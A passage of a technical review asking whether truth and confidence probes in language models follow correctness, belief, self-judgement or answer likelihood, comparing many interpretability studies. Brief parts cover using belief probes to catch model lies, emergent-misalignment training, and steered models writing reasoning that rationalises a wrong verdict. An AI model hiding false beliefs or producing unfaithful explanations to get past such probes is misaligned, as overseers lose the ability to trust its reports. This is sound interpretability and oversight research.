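| OLMo-3-7B, films to maths | 0.686 | 0.776 | 0.441 |

The first column matters most for ordinary probing, because Lu fitted that contrast without self-judgement labels. It still ranked wrong but endorsed answers higher in all eight transfers, with every 95% confidence interval above 0.5. The self-judgement direction also still tracked self-judgement in all eight transfers. The correctness direction scored below 0.5 in all eight, clearly so in seven.

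### Controls for likelihood, questions and length

The wrong but endorsed answers might simply be more probable text. To check this, Lu removed from each score the part predictable from the answer's length and average log-probability per token, then subtracted the AUC of w_R from that of w_J. The difference ranged from 0.138 to 0.761 before the correction and from 0.180 to 0.751 after it, and it was clearly above zero in all eight transfers.

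Log-probability does not explain the film result. Among the conflict answers, both directions ranked the correct but rejected ones below the wrong but endorsed ones, even though the correct ones had higher log-probability in all four models (AUC 0.546 to 0.692). For maths, the wrong but endorsed answers had higher log-probability, and in OLMo the correction cut the gap from 0.334 to 0.180, so some of the maths effect may come from likelihood. Answer mass could still explain either result, because the log-probability of one text does not measure the mass of its answer.

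A more serious worry is that B and C answers mostly come from different questions. Of Qwen2.5-7B's 2,307 maths pairs, only 63 combined a rejected correct answer (B) with an endorsed wrong one (C). In 1,656 pairs, the model endorsed both answers. A signal that reflected only the model's confidence about the question as a whole could therefore rank C above B.

Lu addressed this both when building the directions and when testing them. Rebuilding the directions from differences between two answers to the same question left the gap between 0.130 and 0.748. A separate regression used all four cells and compared only answers to the same question in the new subject. It estimated how much a direction's score changes with correctness when self-judgement is fixed, and with self-judgement when correctness is fixed. For the self-judgement direction, the coefficient was 0.41 to 0.72 for self-judgement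 and 0.11 to 0.27 for correctness. A signal about the question alone couldn't produce these coefficients, because it would be the same for both answers.

Matching B and C answers on length left a gap of at least 0.198. Random directions and directions built from shuffled labels never produced gaps as large as those observed. With the confidence threshold set anywhere between 0.5 and 0.8, the gap was positive in 81% to 90% of the combinations of layer and transfer. A second random draw of answers for Qwen2.5-7B gave gaps of 0.448 and 0.249, compared with 0.450 and 0.302 in the first.

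### MMLU and TruthfulQA

Lu also applied the maths and film directions, without refitting, to 400 MMLU questions and 790 two-option TruthfulQA questions. Four models, two sources and two targets gave 16 transfers. The self-judgement direction ranked C above B in all 16, with AUCs from 0.544 to 0.823. The correctness direction scored below chance in all 16, with AUCs from 0.206 to 0.487, though only 11 of the confidence intervals excluded 0.5.

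In this test, Lu inserted each option letter as if the model had chosen it, rather than using the model's own answers, and then asked the model to judge it. Some of the resulting sets were also very unbalanced. For example, Llama-3.1-8B confidently rejected only 13 correct MMLU options and endorsed 403 wrong ones, so its MMLU result depends on those 13.

Correcting for the option's log-probability and its letter left the gap positive in 15 of the 16 transfers. The exception was OLMo's transfer from films to TruthfulQA, where the gap was −0.030, with a confidence interval that included zero.

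If a model tends to reply "yes", the self-judgement direction might detect a general readiness to agree. To check this, Lu asked for the judgements again using the letters X and Y, once with X meaning correct and once with Y meaning correct, and averaged the two. The gap was positive in all 16 transfers, ranging from 0.176 to 0.682. Four confidence intervals included zero, all from MMLU sets with 13 or fewer B answers. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on the word "yes" in the test judgements, although Lu still built the directions from yes-or-no replies.

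### Why the correctness direction reverses

Self-judgement leaks only slightly into the correctness contrast, so this leakage, which the algebra suggests as an explanation, accounts for little of the first column of the table. Qwen2.5-7B endorsed 93% of the correct maths answers in the sample and 75% of the wrong ones, so the contrast contains only 18% of the self-judgement component in μ_A − μ_D. Removing that component barely helps. The correctness direction w_R still ranks C above B with an AUC of 0.700 on films, compared with 0.722 for the ordinary contrast. The two AUCs differ by about 0.04 or less in seven of the eight transfers.

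The direction that is supposed to isolate correctness must therefore point partly towards self-judgement. Within one subject, w_R scores B above C by an average of

2r·(2r − 2j) = 4(|r|² − r·j)

If r and j were at right angles, this would always be positive. It becomes negative only when r·j exceeds |r|², which requires a large overlap between r and j. When Lu tested directions on new questions from the same subject, w_R performed clearly below chance in five of eight cases.

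One plausible reason is that each cell fixes the model's yes-or-no reply but not its strength. Suppose a model endorses its correct answers with an average probability of 0.98 and its wrong ones with 0.85. Both groups count as endorsed, but the difference between them still reflects how strongly the model endorses an answer. The correctness direction would then be a weaker version of the self-judgement direction, even in a model with no separate representation of correctness. Matching answers on the exact probability of "yes" would test this, but Lu's controls do not include it.

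Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, had a similar problem with a different pair of variables. They grouped answers by correctness and by the entropy of the model's distribution over four options, and counted the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy as confident. They then looked for sparse-autoencoder features that were more active on confident errors than on confident correct answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, 255 features responded to errors in this comparison but not to uncertainty. When they split the questions at the median instead, only 7.5% of the 255 features stayed in the category, and most of the others also responded to uncertainty.

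Despite the reversal, w_R tends to give higher scores to correct answers than to wrong ones when the model's yes-or-no judgement is the same. In the regression on answers to the same question, the coefficient for correctness was positive in every transfer, at 0.10 to 0.23. The coefficient for self-judgement was two to four times as large, at 0.35 to 0.69, so a change of judgement moves the score more than a change in correctness. The correctness coefficient could reflect either a real signal for correctness or how strongly the model endorses an answer.

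All of these directions are differences of means. Sadeghi and Becker found that a trained probe can point in quite a different direction. Such a probe might rank B above C where w_R fails to.

### The exception on maths

The correctness direction clearly worked in one of the eight combinations of model and subject. On new maths questions, Llama-3.1-8B's w_R ranked B above C with an AUC of 0.693. The self-judgement direction scored 0.652 in the opposite order, so both were above chance and the difference between them was within the margin of error. In the other seven combinations, w_R scored between 0.219 and 0.483. When Lu applied Llama's maths direction to questions about film actors, its AUC fell to 0.222, so instead of picking out correct answers against the model's own judgement, it usually did the reverse.

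Length may be part of the reason. Llama's B and C answers in maths, measured together with their questions, differed in length by 1.2 standard deviations. Matching them on length in the transfer from films to maths widened the gap in favour of self-judgement from 0.138 to 0.415. Lu did not match lengths in the test within maths, so w_R could have used length as a cue to correctness there. But length alone can't explain the result, because OLMo's maths conflicts differed in length by almost as much, and its w_R scored only 0.422.

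Correctness in maths may also depend more on features that other models can detect. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. They compared probes on that model's own activations with probes on another model's, and scored them only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Using the model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none on maths. The three models tested included Llama-3.1-8B. A maths probe may therefore detect features of the problem, which would make it less dependent on the model's own judgement, though Ashuach and colleagues did not study activations after an answer.

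### Whether the model uses this information

Lu did not steer any model, so the results can't show that the self-judgement direction affects the model's judgements. Kumaran and colleagues did intervene, though not on that direction. They read Gemma 3 27B's activations at the line break after its answer, before the request for a judgement. Among wrong answers, a probe on these activations separated those the model endorsed from those it rejected with an AUC of 0.892. The answer's average log-probability did no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.481.

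They then replaced the input vectors of the answer's tokens with averages, which almost eliminated the model's ability to tell its correct answers from its wrong ones. Restoring the original layer-30 activation at the line break recovered about 74% of that ability. Replacing only the activation at the line break with an average had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer carries much of the same information.

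The model's later judgement therefore draws on information stored at the end of the answer, which is where Lu recorded activations. But Kumaran and colleagues restored a whole activation with thousands of dimensions, so their experiment can't show which direction mattered or whether it was w_J.

### A shared axis for judgement

A model's judgement of its own answers may be part of a more general representation of judgement. Lu, Song and Wang studied this in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper with the same first author. They asked Qwen2.5-14B whether it supported or opposed statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option," recorded the activation just before each reply, and took the first principal component. At layer 28 of 48, this component accounted for 26% of the variance, and scores along it had a correlation of 0.89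 with the model's decisions.

Adding the direction to the model's activations also made the model rate news headlines more positively. It changed the model's choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect", but not between "apple" and "banana". Lu and colleagues call the direction the Valence-Assent Axis, because it seems to combine approval with agreement that something is true.

The evidence that this is a single axis is weaker than it first looks. Lu and colleagues derived a second direction from simple claims about the order of letters in the alphabet. In Qwen2.5-14B, scores along the two directions had a correlation of 0.995, but the vectors had a correlation of only 0.64. Across eight models, the correlation between the vectors ranged from 0.38 to 0.80. Two different directions can rank a set of statements almost identically if the activations for those statements vary mainly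 along one line that both directions partly follow. The rankings could differ on other statements.

On the alphabet claims, the scores predicted the model's own replies better than they predicted the truth in seven of the eight models. The clearest case was Gemma-2-9B, which was right about only 51% of the claims. The scores predicted its replies with an AUC of 1.000 and the truth with an AUC of 0.706. A graded score can thus contain information about truth that a yes-or-no reply loses, as the strength of an endorsement might in Lu's cells. The exception was the largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, for which the AUC was 0.999 for the truth and 0.938 for the replies. Lu tested no model above 14 billion parameters, so the pattern might not hold for larger ones.

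These activations also come from just before the reply, so the direction may only reflect what the model is about to output. Lu's later design avoids this problem.

The earlier paper has the steering evidence that the later one lacks. When Lu and colleagues steered models towards the wrong verdict, the written reasoning often changed to match. For example, one model wrote that "i" comes before "h" to support the claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet. A steered model's explanation is therefore a poor check on its verdict.

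Nobody has shown that Lu's self-judgement direction is the same as this axis. The two papers use three of the same models, so the angle between the two directions would be easy to measure. If the directions largely coincide, a probe trained on correctness labels could also respond to whether the model approves of a statement, whether or not it is true.

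## Which kind of confidence a probe follows

Yu and colleagues' probes appear to follow answer mass, and Lu's appear to follow self-judgement. Both could reflect one internal state if the two measures usually agree, but if they often disagree, the claim that a probe tracks "the model's confidence" is ambiguous.

### Five measures of confidence

| Measure | How researchers obtain it | What a high value means |
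|---|---|---|
| Answer mass | Sample many continuations and count the answers, or read the scores of option letters | The model usually ends with this answer |
| Sequence likelihood | Average the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens | This wording is a likely continuation |
| P(True) | Show the model an answer, offer "true" and "false" as options, and read the probability of "true" | The model tends to call this answer true |
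| Stated confidence | Ask the model for a number or a phrase | The model reports that it is sure |
| Self-judgement | Ask the model whether its answer is correct and record yes or no | The model endorses the answer |

P(True) and Lu's self-judgement are nearly the same measurement, because Lu also started from the probability of "yes" and then sorted answers into two groups. Stated confidence comes in many formats. For example, the prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) lists ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each with a range of probabilities.

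Answer mass and P(True) can differ widely even when the model has learned all the relevant facts. Suppose a model, asked to name a planet, spreads its answers evenly over all eight. Each answer has a mass of 0.125, but P(True) could be close to 1 for every one, because only the masses have to add up to 1. Benchmarks such as ARC-Challenge hide this difference because each question has only one correct answer.

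Another difference is whether confidence comes from choosing the answer or from checking it afterwards. Neuroscientists distinguish first-order accounts, in which confidence is a readout of the signal that produced the decision, from second-order accounts, in which it comes from a separate evaluation of that decision. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested these accounts on Gemma 3 27B's stated confidence in its trivia answers. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while activations at the line break after the answer explained 38%. Steering at that line break changed the stated confidence, but steering at the last token before the answer, where the model chooses the answer's first word, had no effect.

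These results favour a second-order account of stated confidence. But Kumaran and colleagues measured probability from the tokens of a single answer rather than from repeated samples, so answer mass might explain more than 10%.

### Credence as assent

Philosophers use "credence" for how strongly someone believes a proposition. Language models assign probabilities to tokens, which are not propositions, so it is not obvious what their credences would be. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose asking the model "Is it the case that p?" and adding up the probabilities of every reply that assents, as(p), and every reply that dissents, ds(p). The model's credence in p is then

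cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

If the model assents with probability 0.45, dissents with probability 0.15 and otherwise avoids the question, its credence is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75. This calculation leaves out replies such as "I am quite sure that p", because whether a model's expressions of certainty match its credence should be a separate question.

This is close to P(True), so on this definition Lu's self-judgement measures credence better than answer mass does. The definition also allows a model to be incoherent. For example, it could have a credence of 0.7 in both a claim and its negation, which Hofweber and colleagues would count against its rationality. Answer masses can't reveal this kind of incoherence because they add up to 1 by construction.

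Hofweber and colleagues also argue that models trained only to predict text generally have no beliefs, because a belief is defective if it is false, whereas an internal state of such a model is defective only if it predicts text badly. Training for truthfulness could change this. The four models in Yu and colleagues' main experiments are all base models, so on this view their answer masses measure predictions about text, not strength of belief. Herrmann and Levinstein reject a related argument in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). They point out that a system trained for a goal other than truth can still track the truth as a means to that goal, as humans do despite being products of natural selection.

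### How far the measures agree

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer multiple-choice questions and state their confidence. Each model later chose between showing its answer to a user and replying "I don't know". The study compared stated confidence with the calibrated probability of the chosen option letter, a measure similar to Yu and colleagues' letter-based answer mass.

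Across four models and two datasets, the letter probability separated correct from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.62 to 0.80. Confidence stated as a phrase reached only 0.53 to 0.65. Stated confidence predicted whether the model would later stand by its answer better than it predicted correctness, with an AUC 0.05 to 0.26 higher. For the letter probability, this difference ranged from −0.06 to +0.14.

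The difference alone doesn't prove that stated confidence measures something other than correctness. If a model withheld every answer below some level of stated confidence, that confidence would predict the decision very well even if it were only a noisy estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that it shared with the letter probability. What remained still predicted the decision but separated correct from wrong answers barely better than chance.

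Stated confidence also depends heavily on the format of the request. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) tested three formats on five Qwen2.5 models: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels, and a choice between answering and passing, with a penalty for wrong answers. Rank correlations between the formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. The models gave a number of at least 90 in 87% of cases, but passed in about a quarter of those cases when offered the choice.

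On the 842 test questions with all the measures, agreement among ten sampled answers was the most informative about correctness. Its resolution, which measures how well a score separates questions with high and low accuracy, was twice that of stated confidence. A probe that follows answer mass should therefore look more like a correctness probe than one that follows stated confidence does.

### Directions for accuracy and stated confidence

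In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) compared two of these quantities inside the model. They sampled 50 answers per question and trained a probe to predict the share that were correct. They trained a second probe to predict the confidence the model stated when rating its chance of answering correctly, without giving an answer. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe explained 55% of the variance on test questions and the second explained 85%. The two probes' directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model contains information about its accuracy that its stated confidence doesn't reflect.

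The small cosine is weaker evidence for two separate representations than it seems, because the two probes read activations from different prompts. They were also ridge regressions, which, like the probes Sadeghi and Becker studied, can point away from the difference of means. When Miao and Ungar used differences of means instead, they got cosines as high as +0.26 if the model only rated its confidence, and as low as −0.63 if it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same response. The relationship between the two directions depends on both the method and the prompt.

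The "accuracy" direction may not represent accuracy either. The share of samples that are correct is an estimate of the probability mass on the correct answer. On questions the model usually gets right, that mass rises and falls with concentration. Questions the model consistently gets wrong would separate the two, but Miao and Ungar don't report results for them separately, so their probe might be detecting concentration.

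Steering Llama-3.1-8B along the stated-confidence direction moved its average stated confidence on MMLU from 48.5% down to 18.9% or up to 88.3%, depending on the sign. The model was only rating its confidence in this test, so the result doesn't show whether the vector would also change answer mass.

### Following a probe through a conversation

In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) measured four kinds of confidence before and after a user's second message. The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 200 TriviaQA questions. Tran trained a probe to predict whether the model's first answer was correct, then left the probe unchanged. In one condition the user asked for the answer again, and in another the user disagreed and proposed a plausible wrong answer. The AUCs measure how well correct answers are separated from wrong ones.

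| Measure | Change after asking again | Change after a wrong suggestion | AUC before | AUC after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | −0.10 | −0.17 | 0.564 | 0.729 |
| Sequence likelihood | +0.14 | +0.02 | 0.852 | 0.630 |
| Probe | +0.15 | −0.03 | 0.848 | 0.649 |
| P(True) | +0.01 | −0.26 | 0.852 | 0.862 |

Before the second message, likelihood, P(True) and the probe were equally good at identifying correct answers. After the wrong suggestion, P(True) was as accurate as before, but the probe and likelihood became much worse. This is more consistent with the probe following the model's output than with it following the model's self-judgement. However, the probe had only been trained on first answers, so it may simply have transferred badly to a longer conversation.

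When the user asked again, 81 of the model's wrong answers stayed wrong. The model repeated 67 of them exactly and replaced the other 14 with different wrong answers. Across all 81, the probe's score rose by an average of 0.38. The score also rose by 0.64 when the user supplied the correct answer and the model adopted it, and fell by 0.35 when the user talked the model out of a correct answer. A probe that tracked correctness would move in the same directions in those two cases, so only the rise on answers that stayed wrong is evidence against the probe tracking correctness. Tran concludes that in this model the probe tracks whether an answer persists, not whether it is true.

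These figures come from questions used to train the probe. Training had already pushed the probe's scores for wrong first answers towards 0, so almost any change in the activations would have raised them. On held-out questions, the rise after asking again was still 0.32 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.20 for Llama-3-8B. The result did not replicate in four other models. The rise was 0.07 for Qwen2-7B, with a confidence interval that included zero, and the scores fell for Mistral-7B and Phi-4. Scores for Qwen2.5-14B fell when the user asked again and rose when the user agreed with the answer.

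Answer mass could explain the rise where it does occur. Once an answer is in the conversation, the model is probably more likely to give it again, so the mass of a repeated wrong answer should grow. Sequence likelihood did grow on average, but among the answers that stayed wrong, its changes had little relation to changes in the probe's score (rank correlations between −0.09 and 0.27). Tran didn't sample repeated answers at each turn, so it's unknown whether answer mass would track the probe's score more closely.

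### Why conflict pairs cannot rule out belief

Suppose a model has a direction that represents whether it believes an answer is true. If the model believes that Mercury is the hottest planet, a probe along this direction will score Mercury above Venus, the correct answer. This error occurs because the model is mistaken, not because the direction represents something other than belief.

A belief direction should also show every reversal that Yu and colleagues report. Training on conflict pairs would reverse it, because the model believes the answer labelled wrong in each pair. A probe trained only on wrong answers could learn which of them the model considers more plausible, and would then give its highest score to the answer the model believes. Steering towards "true" could strengthen whatever the model already believes, including its mistakes. All of these results are therefore compatible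 with the view that probes find truth as the model represents it.

The distinction makes little difference for catching honest mistakes, since both kinds of probe would miss them, but it matters a great deal for detecting lies. If a model writes something it believes is false, a belief probe should give the statement a low score, while an answer-mass probe should give it a high score because the lie is the answer the model is likely to write.

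Herrmann and Levinstein set out four requirements for calling an internal representation a belief.

- **Accuracy:** it should match the truth on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** it should respect logic and give the same result when a claim is reworded.
- **Uniformity:** it should work in the same way across subjects.
- **Use:** the model should rely on it when choosing its output.

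The accuracy requirement applies to questions the model should know, so a belief probe can meet it and still fail on conflict pairs. But meeting it is not enough, because many other properties coincide with truth on any set of well-established facts. Two examples are answer mass and being "true and believed by most Westerners".

Coherence is a harder requirement to meet. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to the data for a published truth probe. Its accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after training on other negated sentences. Negation could also help separate belief from answer mass. "Not Mercury" is a true answer to the question about the hottest planet, but a model would almost never write it. If a model knows the facts but gives "Mercury" as the more common reply, a belief probe should score "not Mercury" higher, while a mass probe should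 score "Mercury" higher. Yu and colleagues did not test negated answers.

### Models that play a role

A model playing a character gives answers it would otherwise reject. Role-play therefore separates the probability the model gives an answer from whether it believes the answer, and the model doesn't have to be mistaken for this to happen. The table shows which answer each kind of probe should score higher.

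| Situation | Correctness | Belief | Answer mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model knows the answer and gives it | Right answer | Right answer | Right answer |
| The model is mistaken | Right answer | Wrong answer | Wrong answer |
| The model knows the answer but plays a character who is wrong | Right answer | Right answer | Wrong answer |

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, gave models the identities of ten historical figures, such as Darwin, and five typical people from past eras. They collected false statements that each character would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible aether. They scored these statements with probes trained to separate ordinary true statements from false ones, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

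The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B after three kinds of further training. To measure how often the model defended a claim, the researchers wrote the claim into its reply and then challenged it.

| Training | Rise in probe score | Claims defended |
|---|---|---|
| Answers written in character | +0.05 | 14% |
| A longer procedure designed to instil a character | +0.12 | 62% |
| Narrow training that causes broad misbehaviour ("emergent misalignment") | +0.28 | 56% |

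The first two rows concern claims that the characters would have believed. In the third row, which doesn't involve historical characters, the probe score covers denials of historical atrocities and praise for the people responsible, while the defence rate covers a wider range of false claims.

After training on answers written in character, the model identified itself as the character 98% of the time, but the probe's scores barely moved. With only a system prompt, the model did so 100% of the time, again with little sign that it had come to represent the character's false beliefs as true. If the probe followed whatever the model was likely to say, its scores should have risen much more. This suggests that this probe, at least, follows something closer to belief.

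Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track a statement's likelihood or coherence instead of belief. Training the model on in-character answers raised the score of the characters' false beliefs by only 0.05, to 0.43, so they must have scored about 0.38 beforehand, well above ordinary false statements. This suggests that the probe responds partly to plausibility. The researchers also put the statements in the user's message, so the model was reading them instead of asserting them, although scoring them in the model's own turn made no significant difference.

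The study's main results don't include answer mass, which is the main gap in its evidence on the answer-basin hypothesis. The study tested whether a model had adopted a character by asking about the character's name, birthplace, era, occupation and the most important person in the character's life. A model could pass this test and still give modern answers to many scientific questions. The mass on the character's false beliefs may then not have risen much, so even the score of a probe that followed mass would have barely changed.

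Defenders of the hypothesis have another reply, because Yu and colleagues define answer mass relative to a particular prompt and method of measurement. Asking "Darwin" a question is a different prompt from asking the model directly. Sturgeon and colleagues trained their original probe on plain statements with no character involved, so it may follow the mass that answers have in that neutral setting.

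This reply conflicts with the hypothesis that scores along w_A follow mass under the prompt that produced the activations, because here that prompt includes the character. If the probe still followed the neutral masses, then while speaking in character the model would have to represent what it would say out of character, and such a representation is hard to distinguish from a belief. Defenders could instead say that this truth probe isn't w_A and that another direction in the model follows mass. That would preserve the formal hypothesis, but the broader claim in the paper's subtitle would not hold for this probe.

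To tell these readings apart, researchers would need questions where the character prompt changes which answer has the most probability mass. They would measure the mass with and without the prompt, then use the probe to score the same two answers, placed in the model's own turn both times. A probe that follows mass should change its preferred answer when the character prompt is added, while a probe that follows belief should not.

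## Evidence that probes carry more than confidence

The role-play experiments suggest that at least some truth probes follow something other than the answer a model is likely to give. Several other studies make a similar case by comparing probes with a measure of the model's confidence, but the strength of their evidence depends on the measure. Yu and colleagues' claim is about answer mass, and a probe could outperform text likelihood, entropy or self-judgement while still following answer mass.

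### True statements that are unlikely text

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) ran an early test of whether truth probes merely detect probable text. They made a control set of 10,000 texts that state no facts. Each text ends with either the token LLaMA-13B ranked most likely or the one it ranked 100th. A probe trained on this set learns to separate likely from unlikely text but learns nothing about facts.

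They also wrote simple statements for which truth and likelihood conflict. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives France a higher probability than any other country, so the most likely sentence is false. The table shows how a statement's truth correlates with the log-probability that LLaMA-2-70B gives it.

| Statements | Correlation between truth and log-probability |
|---|---|
| A city is in a country | +0.85 |
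| A city is not in a country | −0.63 |
| A Spanish word means an English word | +0.95 |
| A Spanish word does not mean an English word | −0.89 |

Probes trained on the likely and unlikely texts were accurate on the affirmative translations but did worse than chance on datasets where truth and likelihood conflict. Probes trained on factual statements did better. Adding negated city statements to the training data improved accuracy on negated translations. A commenter on the LessWrong post *How well do truth probes generalise* reports that truth probes on LLaMA-2-70B often work well on both the negated city statements and the negated translations.

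This rules out text likelihood as the explanation, and it also goes some way towards ruling out answer mass. Two statements about the same city share their opening words, so the probability of the opening cancels:

log P(Paris is not in France) − log P(Paris is not in Canada) = log[P(France | opening) / P(Canada | opening)]

If each country has only one common name, the right-hand side is the log-mass contrast between two ways of completing the sentence. Most of the negated pairs are therefore probably conflict pairs by this measure, and a probe that ranks them correctly can't be tracking that contrast.

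A training set with both affirmative and negated statements also comes close to the balanced design that Yu and colleagues' steering experiments lacked, so most of the mass component should cancel. Marks and Tegmark found that a useful direction remained. They added it to the model's activations while the model labelled Spanish translations as TRUE or FALSE. In the table, 0 means steering had no effect, and 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as true ones, or the reverse. Both directions are differences of means.

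| Training data | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City statements and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The balanced direction works better in every column, but the direction from texts with no facts is surprisingly effective. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because truth and likelihood almost coincide on the affirmative translations, but they do not settle the question. Steering on the negated translations would have separated the two directions much more clearly.

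Even the balanced direction may represent the model's own verdict rather than the truth. Marks and Tegmark chose facts that the models were very likely to know, so truth, belief and self-judgement coincide in their data. Answer mass probably coincides with them too when the model is asked whether a statement is true, because most of the mass would be on TRUE for true statements. Marks and Tegmark's control rules out answer mass for completing a sentence as an explanation, but not answer mass for judging whether the sentence is true.

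The results also depend on layer depth and model size. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from false to true for city statements was opposite to the direction for their negations, as it would be if the model encoded only how closely a city and a country are associated. In later layers the two directions aligned. Statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" also had opposite directions in the 13B model, but they shared a direction in the 70B model. Yu and colleagues tested models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, so some of the reversals they found might disappear in a larger model or a later layer.

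Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest why a model might learn such a direction. In ordinary text, true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, so a model that can tell which kind of text it is reading will predict the next statement better. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on data with this pattern. It first memorised individual facts and then, much later in training, learned to separate true from false statements linearly. Unlike answer mass, this kind of representation helps the model continue a text full of errors with more errors. But the model can only check statements against what it has memorised, so the direction would still be wrong wherever the memorised facts are wrong.

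### Probes on common misconceptions

TruthfulQA is a good test of whether probes outperform confidence, because its questions invite mistakes that people often make. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on it for 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. They put a correct or a wrong answer after each question and recorded the activation at the answer's last token. On new questions, the probes separated correct from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.80 for the smallest model and 0.97, the highest, for Llama-3.2-3B.

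For four of the models, Cho and colleagues also report output-based measures. P(True) had an AUC of 0.44 to 0.64, semantic entropy 0.55 to 0.60, and next-token entropy 0.51 to 0.52, while the probes on the same models reached 0.80 to 0.94.

This lead disappeared on standard questions. The table compares P(True) in Qwen2-7B with a simple detector that checks whether an activation is closer to the average activation for correct answers or for wrong ones. SciQ contains science questions, FEVER contains claims to check, and CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge.

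| Measure | TruthfulQA | SciQ | FEVER | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.477 | 0.952 | 0.931 | 0.925 |
| Distance to the two averages | 0.929 | 0.967 | 0.963 | 0.914 |

The TruthfulQA result is good evidence that a probe trained on that dataset doesn't simply reproduce the model's judgement of its own answers. P(True) is a little unstable, since the same model scored 0.64 in one comparison and 0.48 in the other, but both scores are far below the probe's.

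None of these baselines measures answer mass. Semantic entropy, like concentration, describes how much a model's answers to a question vary. If it is computed from the question alone, it is the same for the correct and the wrong answer, so it can't distinguish them however well it reflects the model's confidence. Cho and colleagues also found that probes trained to predict semantic entropy failed to separate correct from wrong answers, and concluded that uncertainty and incorrectness are different. The answer-basin hypothesis predicts the same failure, because it proposes one direction for concentration and another for the mass of each answer. The log-probability of each answer would have been a closer substitute for mass, but Cho and colleagues report no result for it, although they list it among their baselines.

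Their steering experiment gives some indirect evidence. Qwen2-7B wrote its own answers to 617 TruthfulQA questions, and 56% were wrong, judged by whether they shared more words with the listed wrong answers than with the correct ones. If the model favours a wrong answer that often, ranking by answer mass would put the correct answer first only about half the time, and a probe that followed mass could hardly reach an AUC of 0.94.

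The TruthfulQA probe probably doesn't track answer mass, but it may not track correctness either. Chandak and colleagues' small model usually chose the correct option on TruthfulQA without seeing the question, so the answers contain strong cues. Cho and colleagues showed that length isn't one of them, since length alone had an AUC of only 0.54. Their probe still reached 0.926 on paraphrased answers to new questions, but the paraphrases only added a phrase such as "Simply put" before the original answer, so any cues in its wording remained.

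### Other datasets and the model's own answers

The TruthfulQA probe transferred poorly to other questions, which suggests that it had not found a general direction for correctness. Cho and colleagues applied it unchanged to SciQ, FEVER and CommonsenseQA. Its average AUC was between 0.39 and 0.66 in the eight models they tested, with three GPT-2 models at 0.50 to 0.51. Probes trained separately on each dataset did much better, with AUCs of 0.79 to 0.95 on FEVER, for example.

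The hypothesis can explain part of this. On TruthfulQA, the correct answer is the more likely one for some questions and the less likely one for others, so the mass components largely cancel in training. The probe would then have to rely on whatever else separates the answers. If that were mostly a general correctness signal, the probe should have transferred well. Its poor transfer suggests that it relies mainly on features specific to TruthfulQA.

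Training on several datasets together raised the average AUC on a held-out dataset to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models. These averages cover only SciQ, FEVER and CommonsenseQA, where P(True) already predicted correctness very well in the model tested. A shared correctness direction could explain the result, but a direction for self-judgement or answer mass should transfer between those datasets just as well. Training on them and testing on TruthfulQA, where correctness and confidence diverge, would be more informative.

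The probes also had an easier task than a monitor would have in practice, because the researchers supplied the answers. On CommonsenseQA, the detector for Qwen2-7B reached an AUC of 0.957 on supplied answers and 0.688 on answers the model chose. Answer mass could explain this gap simply. The model wouldn't choose most of the supplied wrong answers, so a detector can do well by checking whether the model favours the answer. This cue mostly disappears when the model chooses, because it then favours every answer in the test set. A correctness probe might also do worse on these answers, because the remaining errors are the model's own mistakes, but there is no obvious reason for its AUC to fall this far.

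Cho and colleagues' steering results appear to contradict the hypothesis that probes and steering vectors track only confidence. On Qwen2-7B, changing the steering along the probe's direction from its most negative to its most positive setting lowered the error rate from 61% to 52%. Random directions had almost no effect. Five other models showed the same pattern, with changes of 2.8 to 10.0 percentage points. Steering therefore did more than strengthen answers the model already preferred.

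However, the hypothesis predicts this only for vectors that point towards greater mass. A vector trained on a dataset full of misconceptions may point the other way, in which case adding it would lower the probability of the model's top answers. This would reduce errors on TruthfulQA, where the top answer is often wrong, and increase them on ordinary questions. Cho and colleagues steered only on the kind of question they had trained on, so their results fit both explanations.

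### When a probe and the output disagree

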